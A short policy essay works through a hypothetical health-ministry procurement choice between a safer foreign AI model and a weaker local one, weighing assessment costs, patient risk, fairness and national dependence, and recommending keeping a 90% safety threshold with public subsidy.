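Suppose the health ministry receives two bids for its assistant. A large foreign developer's model handles 95% of risky requests safely in the country's main language. A local company with $2 million in revenue has adapted a small open model that handles 60% of them safely. The local company would show the ministry all its records and let patients' groups choose test questions, while the foreign one offers only its standard contract. The ministry wants an outside assessment of each bid, at $100,000, and plans to accept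 only models that score at least 90%.

Applying the same rule to both companies gives fair results, and patients get the safer assistant. But the cost is unfair, because the assessment takes 5% of the local company's revenue and almost none of its rival's. The local company loses the contract and may close. The ministry then depends on a developer it has little power to question, and the country has less say in future.

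If the ministry exempts the local company, the cost becomes fairer and patients' groups keep their influence. But out of every 1,000 risky requests, the assistant handles 400 badly instead of 50. Patients bear this extra risk, and they probably don't know about it.

Subsidizing the assessment solves only part of the problem, because it doesn't raise the model's score. If large developers fund the subsidy through a levy and help choose the tests, they also gain influence over whether the local company can compete with them.

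The ministry should keep the 90% rule for medical advice, because it can compensate a company for an unfair cost more easily than a patient for a serious injury. It should pay for the local company's assessment from public funds and let it compete for lower-risk work, such as appointment reminders, until its model improves. The ministry should also require the foreign developer to let patients' groups add questions to the tests. This arrangement still leaves the country dependent on a foreign company for its most sensitive service, possibly for years.
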